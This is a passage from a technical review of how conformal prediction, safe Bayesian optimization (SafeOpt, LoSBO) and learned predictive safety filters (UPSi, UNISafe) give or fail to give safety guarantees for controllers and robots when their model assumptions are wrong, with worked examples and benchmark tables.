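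The parabola is an equally extreme case. The interval from −0.14 to 0.81 contains x² exactly when x is between −0.9 and 0.9, so all the misses occur at the two ends.

The average also includes cases that the filter blocks. If a filter accepts 20% of cases and the intervals miss in 10% of all cases, every miss could be among the accepted cases. The intervals would then be wrong for half of the cases the filter accepts.

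One fix is to calibrate separately within each group, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. Luo and colleagues do this for the group of unsafe cases. A group that makes up 5% of 1,000 calibration cases contributes 50, which is enough for 90% coverage within the group. But the designer has to identify the group in advance and record which cases belong to it.

Dividing the data ever more finely does not lead to coverage at every input. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a new proof of this known result. If a method covers the outcome with probability 1 − α at every input, for every possible distribution of independent cases, then its prediction set has infinite expected size at any input that has zero probability of recurring exactly. If the outcomes have a limited range, the expected size is at least 1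 − α times that range. A finite sample almost never contains that exact input, so the data would look the same if the outcome there were completely different.

As Tibshirani and colleagues point out, the textbook interval for linear regression has the right coverage at every input, but it assumes that the data follow a straight line with constant Gaussian noise. So a filter designer who wants a guarantee for a particular action must again rely on assumptions about the world.

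### When conditions change

Calibration data usually come from before deployment, and conditions may change afterwards. The easiest case is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration score the weight

w(x) = (new density at x) / (old density at x),

and takes a weighted quantile. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that this restores coverage if the ratio is known.

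The new case also has a weight, and the calculation treats its score as infinite. Suppose 99 calibration cases have weight 1 and the new case has weight 20. The new case then has 20/119, or 17%, of the total weight. This is more than the 10% that 90% coverage leaves outside the interval, so the interval is infinite and a filter would defer. At x = 3 in the parabola example, the old density is zero and the correct weight is infinite, so the filter would defer there too.

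Analysts have to estimate the weights, and if they leave out the feature that changed, the estimated weights can be close to 1 everywhere. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) lists correctly specified weights among the conditions for validity. Jonkers and Ziegel (2026), in *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts*, allow for estimation error by considering a range of possible weights, and their prediction bands widen as the shift gets stronger. But weighting the inputs doesn't help if the relation between input and outcome changes, as when someone swaps a coin.

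Another approach assumes a limit on the size of the shift instead of estimating it. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that coverage falls by at most ρ if the new distribution is within total variation distance ρ of the old one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If 5% of deployed cases come from a new situation and the rest are unchanged, ρ is at most 0.05, so a guarantee of 90% coverage falls to no less than 85%. This bound holds even if the system is wrong in every new case.

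Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on new, unlabeled inputs, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. Their lower bound on coverage depends on the size of the shift and on the classifier's loss on the old data. In image tests, the method reduced the drop in coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

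A filter can also cause the shift. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), several robots plan around one another with calibrated safety margins. Updating the margins changes how the robots behave, which can change the distribution of future errors and invalidate the calibration.

Coverage can fall far below its target when the data change. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them for 90% coverage on data from February to July 2020, and tested them on later data. Coverage was between 83.6% and 99.9% on held-out cases from the calibration period, but ranged from 12% to 100% on the later data. In the tasks where coverage fell most, the classifiers also became more confident, so a filter based on confidence would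 have let more cases through as errors increased.

Standard tests for distribution shift raised an alarm for all eight tasks, including one that lost only 0.1 percentage points of coverage. The strength of the alarm was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. Lee found that the share of a model's total feature importance that falls on its top feature predicted coverage loss better, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks. The relationship was much weaker for random forests and neural networks, and eight tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

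### Adjusting after each error

If outcomes arrive soon after each prediction, a system can correct its intervals as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error level α with a working level α_t and update it after each outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens later intervals, and each success raises it by 0.0005.

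The proof makes no assumption about the data. If α_t falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so α_t falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With these settings and α₁ = 0.1, the right side is 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000. So the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 28% over the first 1,000 steps, although the actual rate may be much lower.

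Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of stock prices with a standard financial model. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, intervals with a fixed α failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals, averaged over two-year windows, stayed close to 90%.

A two-year average is of little use to someone the system harms in the first week. If a sudden change makes every error larger than any calibration score, and the scores stay the same, the adaptive method misses 23 times in a row before the interval becomes infinite. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee, of average coverage over the stream. A system could meet it without learning anything about the inputs, by giving an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

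### Safe optimization with feedback

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use similar updates to repair SafeOpt, whose guarantee of no violations assumes the right kernel and a valid norm bound. SafeOpt allows an action only if the lower bound mean(x) − βσ(x) satisfies the safety constraint. Zhang and colleagues drop both assumptions, tolerate a violation rate α over T trials, and adjust β with the rule

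Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η(err_t − a).

Here err_t is 1 if trial t violated the constraint, η is a step size, and a is a target slightly below α. The algorithm sets β so that a normal distribution has probability Δ_t within β standard deviations of its mean. For example, Δ_t = 0.95 gives β = 1.96. If Δ_t reaches 1, β is infinite and the algorithm may use only actions the designer already knows are safe.

No violation can then occur while Δ_t is 1 or more, so Δ_t never exceeds 1 + η(1 − a). Adding up the updates gives

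violation rate ≤ a + (1 + η(1 − a) − Δ₁) / (ηT),

and the algorithm chooses a so that the right side equals α. For 50 trials with α = 0.3, η = 2 and Δ₁ = 0, a is about 0.276.

Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any α above zero, but the proof fails if a is negative. The user must therefore tolerate at least 1 + (1 − Δ₁)/η violations over the whole run, or 1.5 with these settings. The guarantee also limits the number of violations but not their severity. In one experiment, a violation is a film recommendation rated below 4 out of 5. A violation rate of 30% may be acceptable there, but it would not be for collisions.

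In a simulation without noise, Zhang and colleagues used a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of the run, while the adaptive version's rate stayed below its 30% target throughout.

The method depends on seeing violations. If harm appears only years later, or nobody records it, err_t stays at 0, Δ_t falls, and the filter becomes more permissive even as the actions it allows cause harm. To account for noisy readings, Zhang and colleagues count any reading below a positive margin as a violation, which requires a bound on the noise. For 25 trials, 90% confidence and Gaussian noise, the margin is about 2.6 noise standard deviations.

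Sometimes a violation cannot be observed even in principle. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, consider a drug trial in which a new treatment must not be much worse than standard care. If a patient gets the new drug, no one can observe how standard care would have worked for them. Avery and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on that missing outcome with split conformal prediction, and lower the tolerated violation rate to allow for errors in the bound. The method then depends on exchangeability again, or on correct weights if the patients differ from those in the calibration data.

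### A second model that predicts errors

Conformal methods turn held-out errors into a single number or a few. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, use them to train a second model, which predicts the first model's error at each input. The method's full name is Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction. Its score is

u(x) = e(x) − a(x),

where e(x) is the predicted error and a(x) is an estimate of the irreducible noise. With squared error, the target is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average, so the score includes the bias that ensembles and posteriors leave out.

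Lahlou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process fitted to data on both sides of a gap. Its reported standard deviation was much too small in the gap, and was close to zero almost everywhere after they added five observations to the fit. When they instead used those observations to learn how reported variances relate to actual errors, the uncertainty scores in the gap were much more reasonable.

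A flexible second model trained on enough held-out cases would learn the squared error of the straight line fitted to the parabola, (x² − 1/3)², almost exactly on [−1, 1]. The filter could then accept inputs near x = 0.58, where the line matches the parabola, and block those near x = 1. Scores that depend only on the spread of the fitted lines cannot do this.

But at x = 3, the second model also has to extrapolate. If it uses the nearest held-out case, it predicts a squared error of 0.44, while the actual squared error is 75. A fourth-degree polynomial would predict the error exactly, but an analyst with reason to trust such a polynomial at x = 3 could have fitted a parabola in the first place. If the true function is straight up to x = 1 and then bends, all the held-out errors are zero, so the second model also predicts zero error at x = 3.

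The second model can fail in other ways. The first model's errors on its own training data are too small to learn from, so the second model needs held-out cases. If a(x) is too large, subtracting it hides part of the bias. Lahlou and colleagues recommend the cautious choice of a(x) = 0 when the noise is unknown. When the first model keeps learning, its old errors go out of date. Lahlou and colleagues found that the input alone could not then predict the error well enough, so they added features such as the density of nearby data and the first model's variance. The variance helps only if it differs between inputs the first model gets right and inputs it gets wrong.

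### Posterior predictive checks

Bayesian statisticians often test a model with a posterior predictive check. They draw parameters from the posterior, use them to simulate new datasets, and compare a chosen feature of the simulated data with that of the real data. If the real value lies far outside the range of simulated values, the model is wrong in that respect.

The result depends on which feature is checked. With 100 observations of the parabola, checking the overall mean and variance of y does not reveal a problem with the straight line, because the fit matches both. For inputs beyond ±0.75, however, the real average of y is about 0.77, while the simulated averages center on 0.33, more than six standard deviations lower. This gives a designer good reason to distrust the line everywhere, including at x = 3.

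Passing a check is much weaker evidence. The simulations use the same inputs as the real data, so the comparison doesn't cover regions without data. Two models that agree wherever there are data get the same result on every such check, even if they disagree elsewhere. The function that bends at x = 1 would therefore pass all of them.

Designers can test extrapolation more directly by withholding a whole block of inputs instead of random cases. A line fitted to the parabola on [−1, 0.5] predicts −0.375 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. This error is about twice the error there of a line fitted to the full range, so the test gives some warning about x = 3. But for the function that bends at x = 1, a fitted line would perfectly predict any block withheld from [−1, 1].

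## Experiments on safe optimization with Gaussian processes

The checks described so far compare a model with existing data. An engineer who tunes a machine by trial and error also has to try new settings, because the best ones may be among them, but some may damage the machine. Safe Bayesian optimization automates this search by fitting a GP to the results so far and using the GP's uncertainty to decide which untried settings are safe enough to try. Researchers can run such an algorithm thousands of times on functions they made themselves and count how often a wrong assumption leads to an unsafe trial.

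### How SafeOpt chooses its next trial

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known algorithm of this kind. Suppose an engineer is tuning one controller gain, each trial returns a noisy performance score, and a true score below 0 means damage. SafeOpt needs at least one gain that the engineer knows is safe and a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the true score can change with the gain. Each round has five steps.

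1. Update the GP and compute the bounds mean(x) ± βσ(x) for every gain x on a grid. SafeOpt intersects these with the bounds from earlier rounds, so they can only get tighter.
2. Extend the safe set. If a safe gain has a lower bound of 0.8 and L is 2, the true score cannot fall below 0 within a distance of 0.4, so all gains within that distance join the set.
3. Find the potential maximizers. These are the safe gains whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set, so any of them could be the best gain.
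4. Find the potential expanders. These are the safe gains whose upper bound is so high that a good result there could bring new gains into the safe set.
5. Among the maximizers and expanders, try the gain with the widest interval, and add the result to the data.

The second step also uses lower bounds at untried gains. Suppose the GP predicts a score between 0.6 and 1.0 at an untried gain of 0.8, but the true score there is 0.1. SafeOpt then accepts every gain up to 1.1, although the score could fall to 0 at a gain of 0.85. Later rounds don't correct the mistake, because the safe set never shrinks. Every unsafe trial is a silent failure, since SafeOpt only tries gains it has classified as safe.

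*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) brought the algorithm to robotics. The paper's variant, popular among roboticists, drops L and accepts any setting whose own lower bound is above the safety threshold. This makes safety depend entirely on the GP.

### A scaling factor of 2

SafeOpt's guarantee requires β to come from a valid error bound, such as the one Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe published in 2021. Most practical applications instead use a constant such as 2 or 3, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review covering 110 hardware studies.

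In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested how often the bounds fail under this shortcut. They drew 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel. For each function, they generated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy observations, fitted a GP with β = 2 to each dataset, and checked whether the function stayed within the bounds everywhere. On average, the function left the bounds in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets.

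The GP had the correct kernel and length scale, so the fault was in the scaling factor β. Even without noise, the GP's error can be as large as the function's norm times σ, so β = 2 is guaranteed to be enough only for norms up to 2. A function with norm 10 can reach a value of 10, but a GP with a prior standard deviation of 1 and β = 2 has bounds of −2 and 2 before any data are collected.

The number of violations varied greatly between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. If each function had left its bounds either in every dataset or in none, the standard deviation would have been 4,453, which is not much higher. So a minority of functions probably left their bounds in nearly every dataset, and most of the others rarely did. If a GP is overconfident about a machine, collecting a new dataset from the same machine is therefore unlikely to help.

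A function can leave its bounds harmlessly, for example at inputs the optimizer never tries. The observations in this experiment all came from inputs between 0 and 1, while the check covered −2 to 2, so some of the violations may have been far from any data. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2, a correct L, and a safety threshold slightly below each function's average value. On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial. The average across all 100 functions was 3.95% of runs.

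Users can't safely find a better β by experimenting on the machine. Zhang and colleagues' online correction raises β after violations, but SafeOpt is meant for machines where even one violation is unacceptable.

### A norm bound that is too small

To restore the guarantee, Fiedler and colleagues propose Real-β-SafeOpt, which is ordinary SafeOpt with β computed from a slightly sharper version of the 2021 bound. The user no longer guesses β but must supply the norm bound B.

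When the algorithm used the true norm, B = 10, and a permitted failure probability of 1%, none of the 10,000 runs on the worst function included an unsafe trial. When it used B = 2.5, 1,338 runs did, although the guarantee would have allowed only about 100 if its assumption had been true. This is a closer test of misspecification than the experiment with β = 2, because the algorithm follows the theory exactly and only the assumption about the function is wrong.

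The table gives results for all 100 functions. Final performance is how far the chosen setting's true value lies above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the best possible value.

| Setting | Search never started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
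| B = 10 (true norm) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With B = 2.5, the average failure rate of 0.86% is below the permitted 1%, so a test that reported only the average would not have revealed the problem. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and someone whose machine resembles the worst function would see failures at 13 times the permitted rate.

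The table also shows why people may end up with a B that is too small. The search fails to start in almost a third of the runs with the correct value, and in more than two thirds if that value is doubled as a precaution. An engineer who chose B by how well the search performs would prefer 2.5 over 10.

Prior knowledge doesn't help much in choosing B either. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Later work has relaxed other assumptions without removing the need for this bound. For example, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many kinds of noise but still takes the norm as an input.

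### A length scale that is too long

Fiedler and colleagues also tested Real-β-SafeOpt with the wrong kernel. They generated functions from a Matérn kernel and gave the GP a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function can't have a lower failure rate than the average. If either figure is right, at least one function had unsafe trials in more than 9% of its runs, when the permitted rate was 1%.

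A wrong length scale has much the same effect as a norm bound that is too small. For a Matérn-3/2 kernel in one dimension, making the length scale four times longer can multiply a function's norm by up to 4^1.5 = 8. A function with norm 10 under the true kernel may therefore have a norm of up to 80 under the assumed one, so B = 10 is no longer a valid bound.

When the model's length scale was a fifth of the true one, the search performed considerably worse. With the right length scale, using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn-3/2 kernel barely changed performance. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel. The type of kernel matters most far from the data, but a SafeOpt run moves outward in small steps from known safe points, so it depends mostly on short-range predictions.

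*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in simulated mobile phone networks, where the algorithm adjusts settings such as the width of an antenna's beam. Changing the length scale widened the region the algorithm treated as safe, which made it explore more but also increased the risk of unsafe choices.

### A limit on the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues' other proposal takes the GP out of the safety decision. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) extends the safe set only from actual measurements. If a trial at x gave the score y, and the noise is never larger than E, then a new setting x′ joins the safe set if

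y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ safety threshold.

The proof starts from the limit on the noise, which means the true score at x is at least y − E. Between x and x′, the score can fall by at most L times the distance. With a measured score of 0.9, E = 0.1, L = 2 and a threshold of 0, all settings within 0.4 of x are safe. The algorithm still uses the GP to choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad kernel or a bad β can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

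In the experiments on 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials and failed to start in only 0.018% of runs. Its final performance was 90.9%, better than that of SafeOpt with the true norm. LoSBO could use β = 2 to choose its trials without affecting safety, which let it explore more aggressively than Real-β-SafeOpt. There is no proof that LoSBO eventually finds the best safe setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can get stuck on unusual functions, although they never saw this happen.

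LoSBO was certain to have no violations, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%. With a wrong L, LoSBO can fail without warning, as SafeOpt can. If L is really 4 in the example above, the score could fall from 0.8 to −0.8 at a distance of 0.4, and LoSBO would still accept that setting.

Still, LoSBO's assumption about the function is weaker than SafeOpt's. For a squared exponential kernel with variance 1, no function with norm B can be steeper than B divided by the length scale, so a valid norm bound gives a valid L. The reverse isn't true, since a gently sloping function can have an infinite norm. L is also easier to interpret. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Measuring it on the machine is circular, because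 the measurements would already have to be safe.

Even a careful estimate of L from safe settings can be far too low. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that performance often changes most abruptly near the unsafe region. In its example, a system's deviation from its target is multiplied by a constant *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With *a* = 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. Trials that keep *a* far below 1 would not reveal such a steep change.

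### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm bound but let the algorithm estimate it. Before each trial, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel's function space that agree with the measurements, up to noise. It discards the functions with the largest norms (nearly 80 with the paper's settings) and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network trained on artificial functions also estimates the norm, and the algorithm uses that estimate instead if it is higher.

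The argument resembles conformal prediction. If the true function's norm is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking with the random norms, it will seldom be among the few that the algorithm discards. The new assumption is therefore that the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody can sample from the distribution that the true function came from, so the assumption amounts to a prior on that function. With their settings, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that a whole run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%.

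The guarantee for a whole run seems too strong. According to the proof, the algorithm keeps the smaller of its new and previous estimates, so if one estimate is too low, the estimate stays too low for the rest of the run. If each of 30 estimates has a 90% chance of being high enough, the smallest may well be too low.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice. However, Tokmak and colleagues built these functions by adding up randomly placed kernel functions, and Fiedler and colleagues had found no problems in their 2021 experiments when they used functions built this way.

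They also compared their algorithm with SafeOpt on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a walking robot. They first trained a controller in one simulation, then changed the physics, for example by adding wind, and let the algorithms adjust the controller. With a small guess for the norm, SafeOpt often caused failures, such as crashing the lander. With a large guess, it mostly explored too little or stopped early. The new algorithm improved every controller without a failure. It also tuned a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of which were unsafe.

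In one experiment, Tokmak and colleagues tested misspecification directly by running their algorithm on a test function with kernels different from the one that had generated it. The algorithm remained safe, though they note that no guarantee covers this case. The algorithm uses the kernel in the GP and also, together with the estimated norm, in place of L, so a wrong kernel affects it in two ways. The result is encouraging, but one test function is little evidence, since even SafeOpt with β = 2 stayed safe in 96% of runs on average.

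### Cars, drives and race tracks

In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to several safety constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. After a simulated sideways disturbance, it also had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second, because faster turning indicates that the steering is oscillating.

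In simulation, they tuned one, two or three parameters, with 100 runs per experiment. Neither their algorithm nor SafeOpt-MC, a version of SafeOpt for several constraints, made an unsafe trial. So SafeOpt can be safe with reasonable settings even without a valid norm bound. But all these runs used one controller on one track. The experiments with random functions suggest that failures depend more on the function than on the run. If so, 100 safe runs on this car are only weak evidence that SafeOpt would be safe on another.

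On the real car, Menn and colleagues ran only their own algorithm. It improved the controller by 70% in 15 trials with one parameter and by 28% in 13 trials with three. All the trials were safe, even though faults in the communication protocol sent the algorithm some false measurements. However, the proof does not cover measurement errors larger than the noise limit.

Choosing L for the test also took a lot of judgement. For the turning constraint, Menn and colleagues used L = 3 in simulation and L = 1.5 on the car, based on expert knowledge and what they had learned from the simulations. Halving L doubles how far from each measurement the method can declare new settings safe.

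According to Stenger and colleagues, Wischnewski and colleagues traced safety violations in a 2019 study to misspecified GP settings. The study tuned a single parameter that controls how close a race car drives to its acceleration limits. It used β = 2 and a kernel with a short length scale, which is the usual cautious choice. Menn and colleagues also mention the violations, but neither they nor Stenger and colleagues report how many there were or how serious they were.

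Menn and colleagues cite two 2021 studies, by König and colleagues and by Dörschel and colleagues, in which SafeOpt-MC violated constraints when the researchers refitted the kernel's parameters during the search. This is plausible because all the data in a safe search come from the safe region. If the function is smooth there, refitting can increase the length scale, which enlarges the safe set just as the search approaches areas where the function varies more sharply.

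Many researchers therefore fix the kernel's parameters before the search starts, as Stenger and colleagues note. But it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function, and once they are fixed, the GP's uncertainty no longer responds to surprising measurements. SafeOpt and its variants have nevertheless worked on quadrotors, legged robots and rotating drives. Fiedler and colleagues conclude from this record and their own experiments that, in practice, these algorithms are cautious but do not guarantee safety. Such caution may be enough when a failed trial only wastes time, but not when it destroys the machine or injures someone.

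## Experiments on safety filters with learned neural dynamics

SafeOpt tunes a few settings at a time and needs only a modest number of trials. A robot that learns by moving has to check a new action many times a second, using a model that predicts how its whole body and surroundings will respond. Gaussian processes scale poorly to the amount of data such a model needs, so many recent filters use ensembles of neural networks instead.

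### Checking an action by simulating it

A predictive safety filter simulates a proposed action before the machine carries it out. Suppose a learning algorithm tells a car to accelerate. The filter searches for a ten-action plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one and that meets two conditions. Every state the car could reach, whatever the noise, must be safe. Every possible final state must also lie in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the car safe indefinitely. Without the second condition, the filter could accept a plan that is safe for ten steps but leaves the car too close to a wall to stop in time.

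If the proposed acceleration fits into such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest action that does fit. The car carries out only the first action of the plan, and the filter then repeats the search from the new state.

The search makes errors in the model more dangerous. It looks for any plan that the model predicts is safe, including plans that look safe only because the model is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.

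### Where UPSi trusts its model

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter meant to prevent model exploitation. Each of its five networks predicts an average next state and a noise variance. UPSi uses the harmonic mean of the five noise variances as the aleatoric variance. It combines the five averages into one prediction, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise. The epistemic variance is the mean squared distance between the networks' averages and this combined prediction.

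For a state with a single dimension, the certainty measure is

certainty = aleatoric variance / (aleatoric variance + epistemic variance).

The certainty is 1 if the networks agree perfectly and approaches 0 as they diverge. UPSi requires every step of a plan to stay in a trusted region, where the certainty is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 allows an epistemic variance of up to one ninth of the aleatoric variance.

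UPSi averages its measure of agreement over all state dimensions, so agreement on most of them can hide disagreement on one. One simulated drone in the benchmark has a 12-dimensional state and a threshold of 0.9. If the networks' predictions matched perfectly on 11 dimensions and differed greatly on the twelfth, the average would be about 11/12, or 0.92, and UPSi would still trust the model. The twelfth dimension could be the roll angle, which the task limits to 10 degrees in either direction.

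### Reachable sets and the assumption of no bias

Within the trusted region, UPSi calculates a reachable set for each future step, which should contain every state the system could be in by then. The sets are ellipsoids around the predicted path. In one dimension the formulas reduce to a simple rule for the radius r:

r(next step) = |F| × r + largest possible noise + linearization error.

Here F measures how strongly a deviation at one step carries over to the next. The linearization error bounds the inaccuracy of UPSi's locally linear approximation of the system. The noise term comes from the aleatoric variance alone. Disagreement among the networks never widens the set, since UPSi uses it only to check whether the model is reliable.

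Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that these sets contain every reachable state if several assumptions hold. The system must be smooth, with known limits on how sharply it can change, and the noise estimate must never be too small. Their Assumption 3 is that the model's bias is negligible throughout the trusted region, so the average next state is the same in the model and in reality. They write that this "typically holds given sufficient representational capacity".

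Suppose F is 1, the noise is at most 0.1 per step, and there is no linearization error. After ten steps the radius is 1. If all five networks are wrong by 0.05 per step in the same direction, the system can end up as far as 1.5 from its predicted position. The filter would accept a plan that passes 1.2 from a ledge. The certainty would stay at 1 because the networks agree.

Assumption 3 therefore rules out the error that causes silent failures. A large network can still violate this assumption, because missing inputs and regularization can bias it. The networks in an ensemble usually share these faults, as well as their data and design.

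If the networks absorb the model's bias into their learned noise estimate, the model looks more trustworthy, but the noise term also grows. Take a noise variance of 1, a bias of 3 and an epistemic variance of 0.04. The certainty is 1/1.04, or 0.96, when the noise estimate excludes the bias. Absorbing the bias raises the noise estimate to 10 and the certainty to 0.996. The noise term also becomes about three times as large, and the wider set may well contain the true state. This protection works only where the training data reveal the bias.

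### UPSi's benchmark results

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the reachable sets on a simulated cart that balances a pole. In 100,000 runs, the trajectories stayed inside the predicted sets. This supports the geometry of the method but provides little evidence about Assumption 3, because they had trained the networks on 30,000 simulated runs to make them highly accurate and assumed that the test took place in the trusted region.

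They then compared UPSi with XMPSC, a 2024 filter by Gronauer and colleagues that also uses an ensemble but has no rule against plans that enter poorly understood regions. They ran each method eight times on each of three tasks, which were a pendulum, the cart and pole, and the drone. UPSi had fewer safety violations during learning than XMPSC, especially with the cart and the drone, and the controllers it produced performed about as well as those trained without a filter.

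Frauenknecht and colleagues plot the violations as curves but don't give totals. They do report how often each filter failed to find a safe plan, which is different from a violation, and how often it changed the proposed action.

| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty threshold | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability that UPSi's sets are meant to cover | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Training steps without a safe plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
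| Training steps without a safe plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |

This version of UPSi gives up the formal guarantees. It leaves out the linearization error and checks the certainty only along the predicted path, not across the whole set. For the drone, the sets cover only 40% of the probability that the model itself assigns to future states. When UPSi finds no safe plan, it continues with the last one it found. Once that plan runs out, it carries out the proposed action unfiltered, even though it has detected a problem.

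The results are good evidence that UPSi is safer than XMPSC on these tasks, but they don't isolate the benefit of the certainty threshold, because UPSi also intervenes much more often and calculates its sets differently. UPSi is not yet fast enough for a real drone, since each decision took 10 to 26 seconds.

### Filtering from camera images

UPSi works with measured quantities such as angles and speeds, while UNISafe, the robot-arm filter of Seo and colleagues, uses camera images. UNISafe's world model compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers meant to contain everything relevant to predicting the future.

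UNISafe doesn't search for a plan at every step. It learns a value function V in advance, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure from a given latent state z if it does its best to avoid it. Leaving out a discount factor, the rule is

V(z) = the smaller of the safety margin at z and the best V the robot can reach in one step.

The margin is negative if a classifier detects a failure, such as a fallen block, or if the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the threshold. During operation, the filter predicts one step ahead and switches to a fallback policy if V is close to zero or below. Because V is the smallest margin along a path, one highly uncertain step rules out the path, even if the later steps look normal.

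Seo and colleagues tested their calibrated threshold on a simulated car, using training data that contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. The filter recognized 95% of unsafe states and accepted 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognized to 43%. The calibration worked well here, but its guarantee covers only false alarms.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. LatentSafe is the same kind of filter without the uncertainty score.

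| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, simpler score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The simpler score is the variance of the networks' average predictions, without trying to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Its failure rate is too close to UNISafe's for 1,000 runs to show a real difference, but it left far more attempts unfinished.

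UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. Some of these failures may not have been silent, because the fallback policy can also drop the block after the filter has stepped in.

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 720 attempts, including 90 failures. When they replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, UNISafe prevented more collapses than LatentSafe. It also let a human operator tilt and pull blocks freely as long as the movements resembled the training data.

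*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* argues that UNISafe can be too cautious because it keeps the robot out of unfamiliar regions that are safe. Its own method learns a value function without an uncertainty score and adjusts the switching threshold during operation based on observed prediction errors.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction for a familiar step can still be imprecise or biased, and that the filter then relies on that prediction. They add that their ensemble is separate from the world model and may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty.

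### Imagined trajectories that drift back to familiar ground

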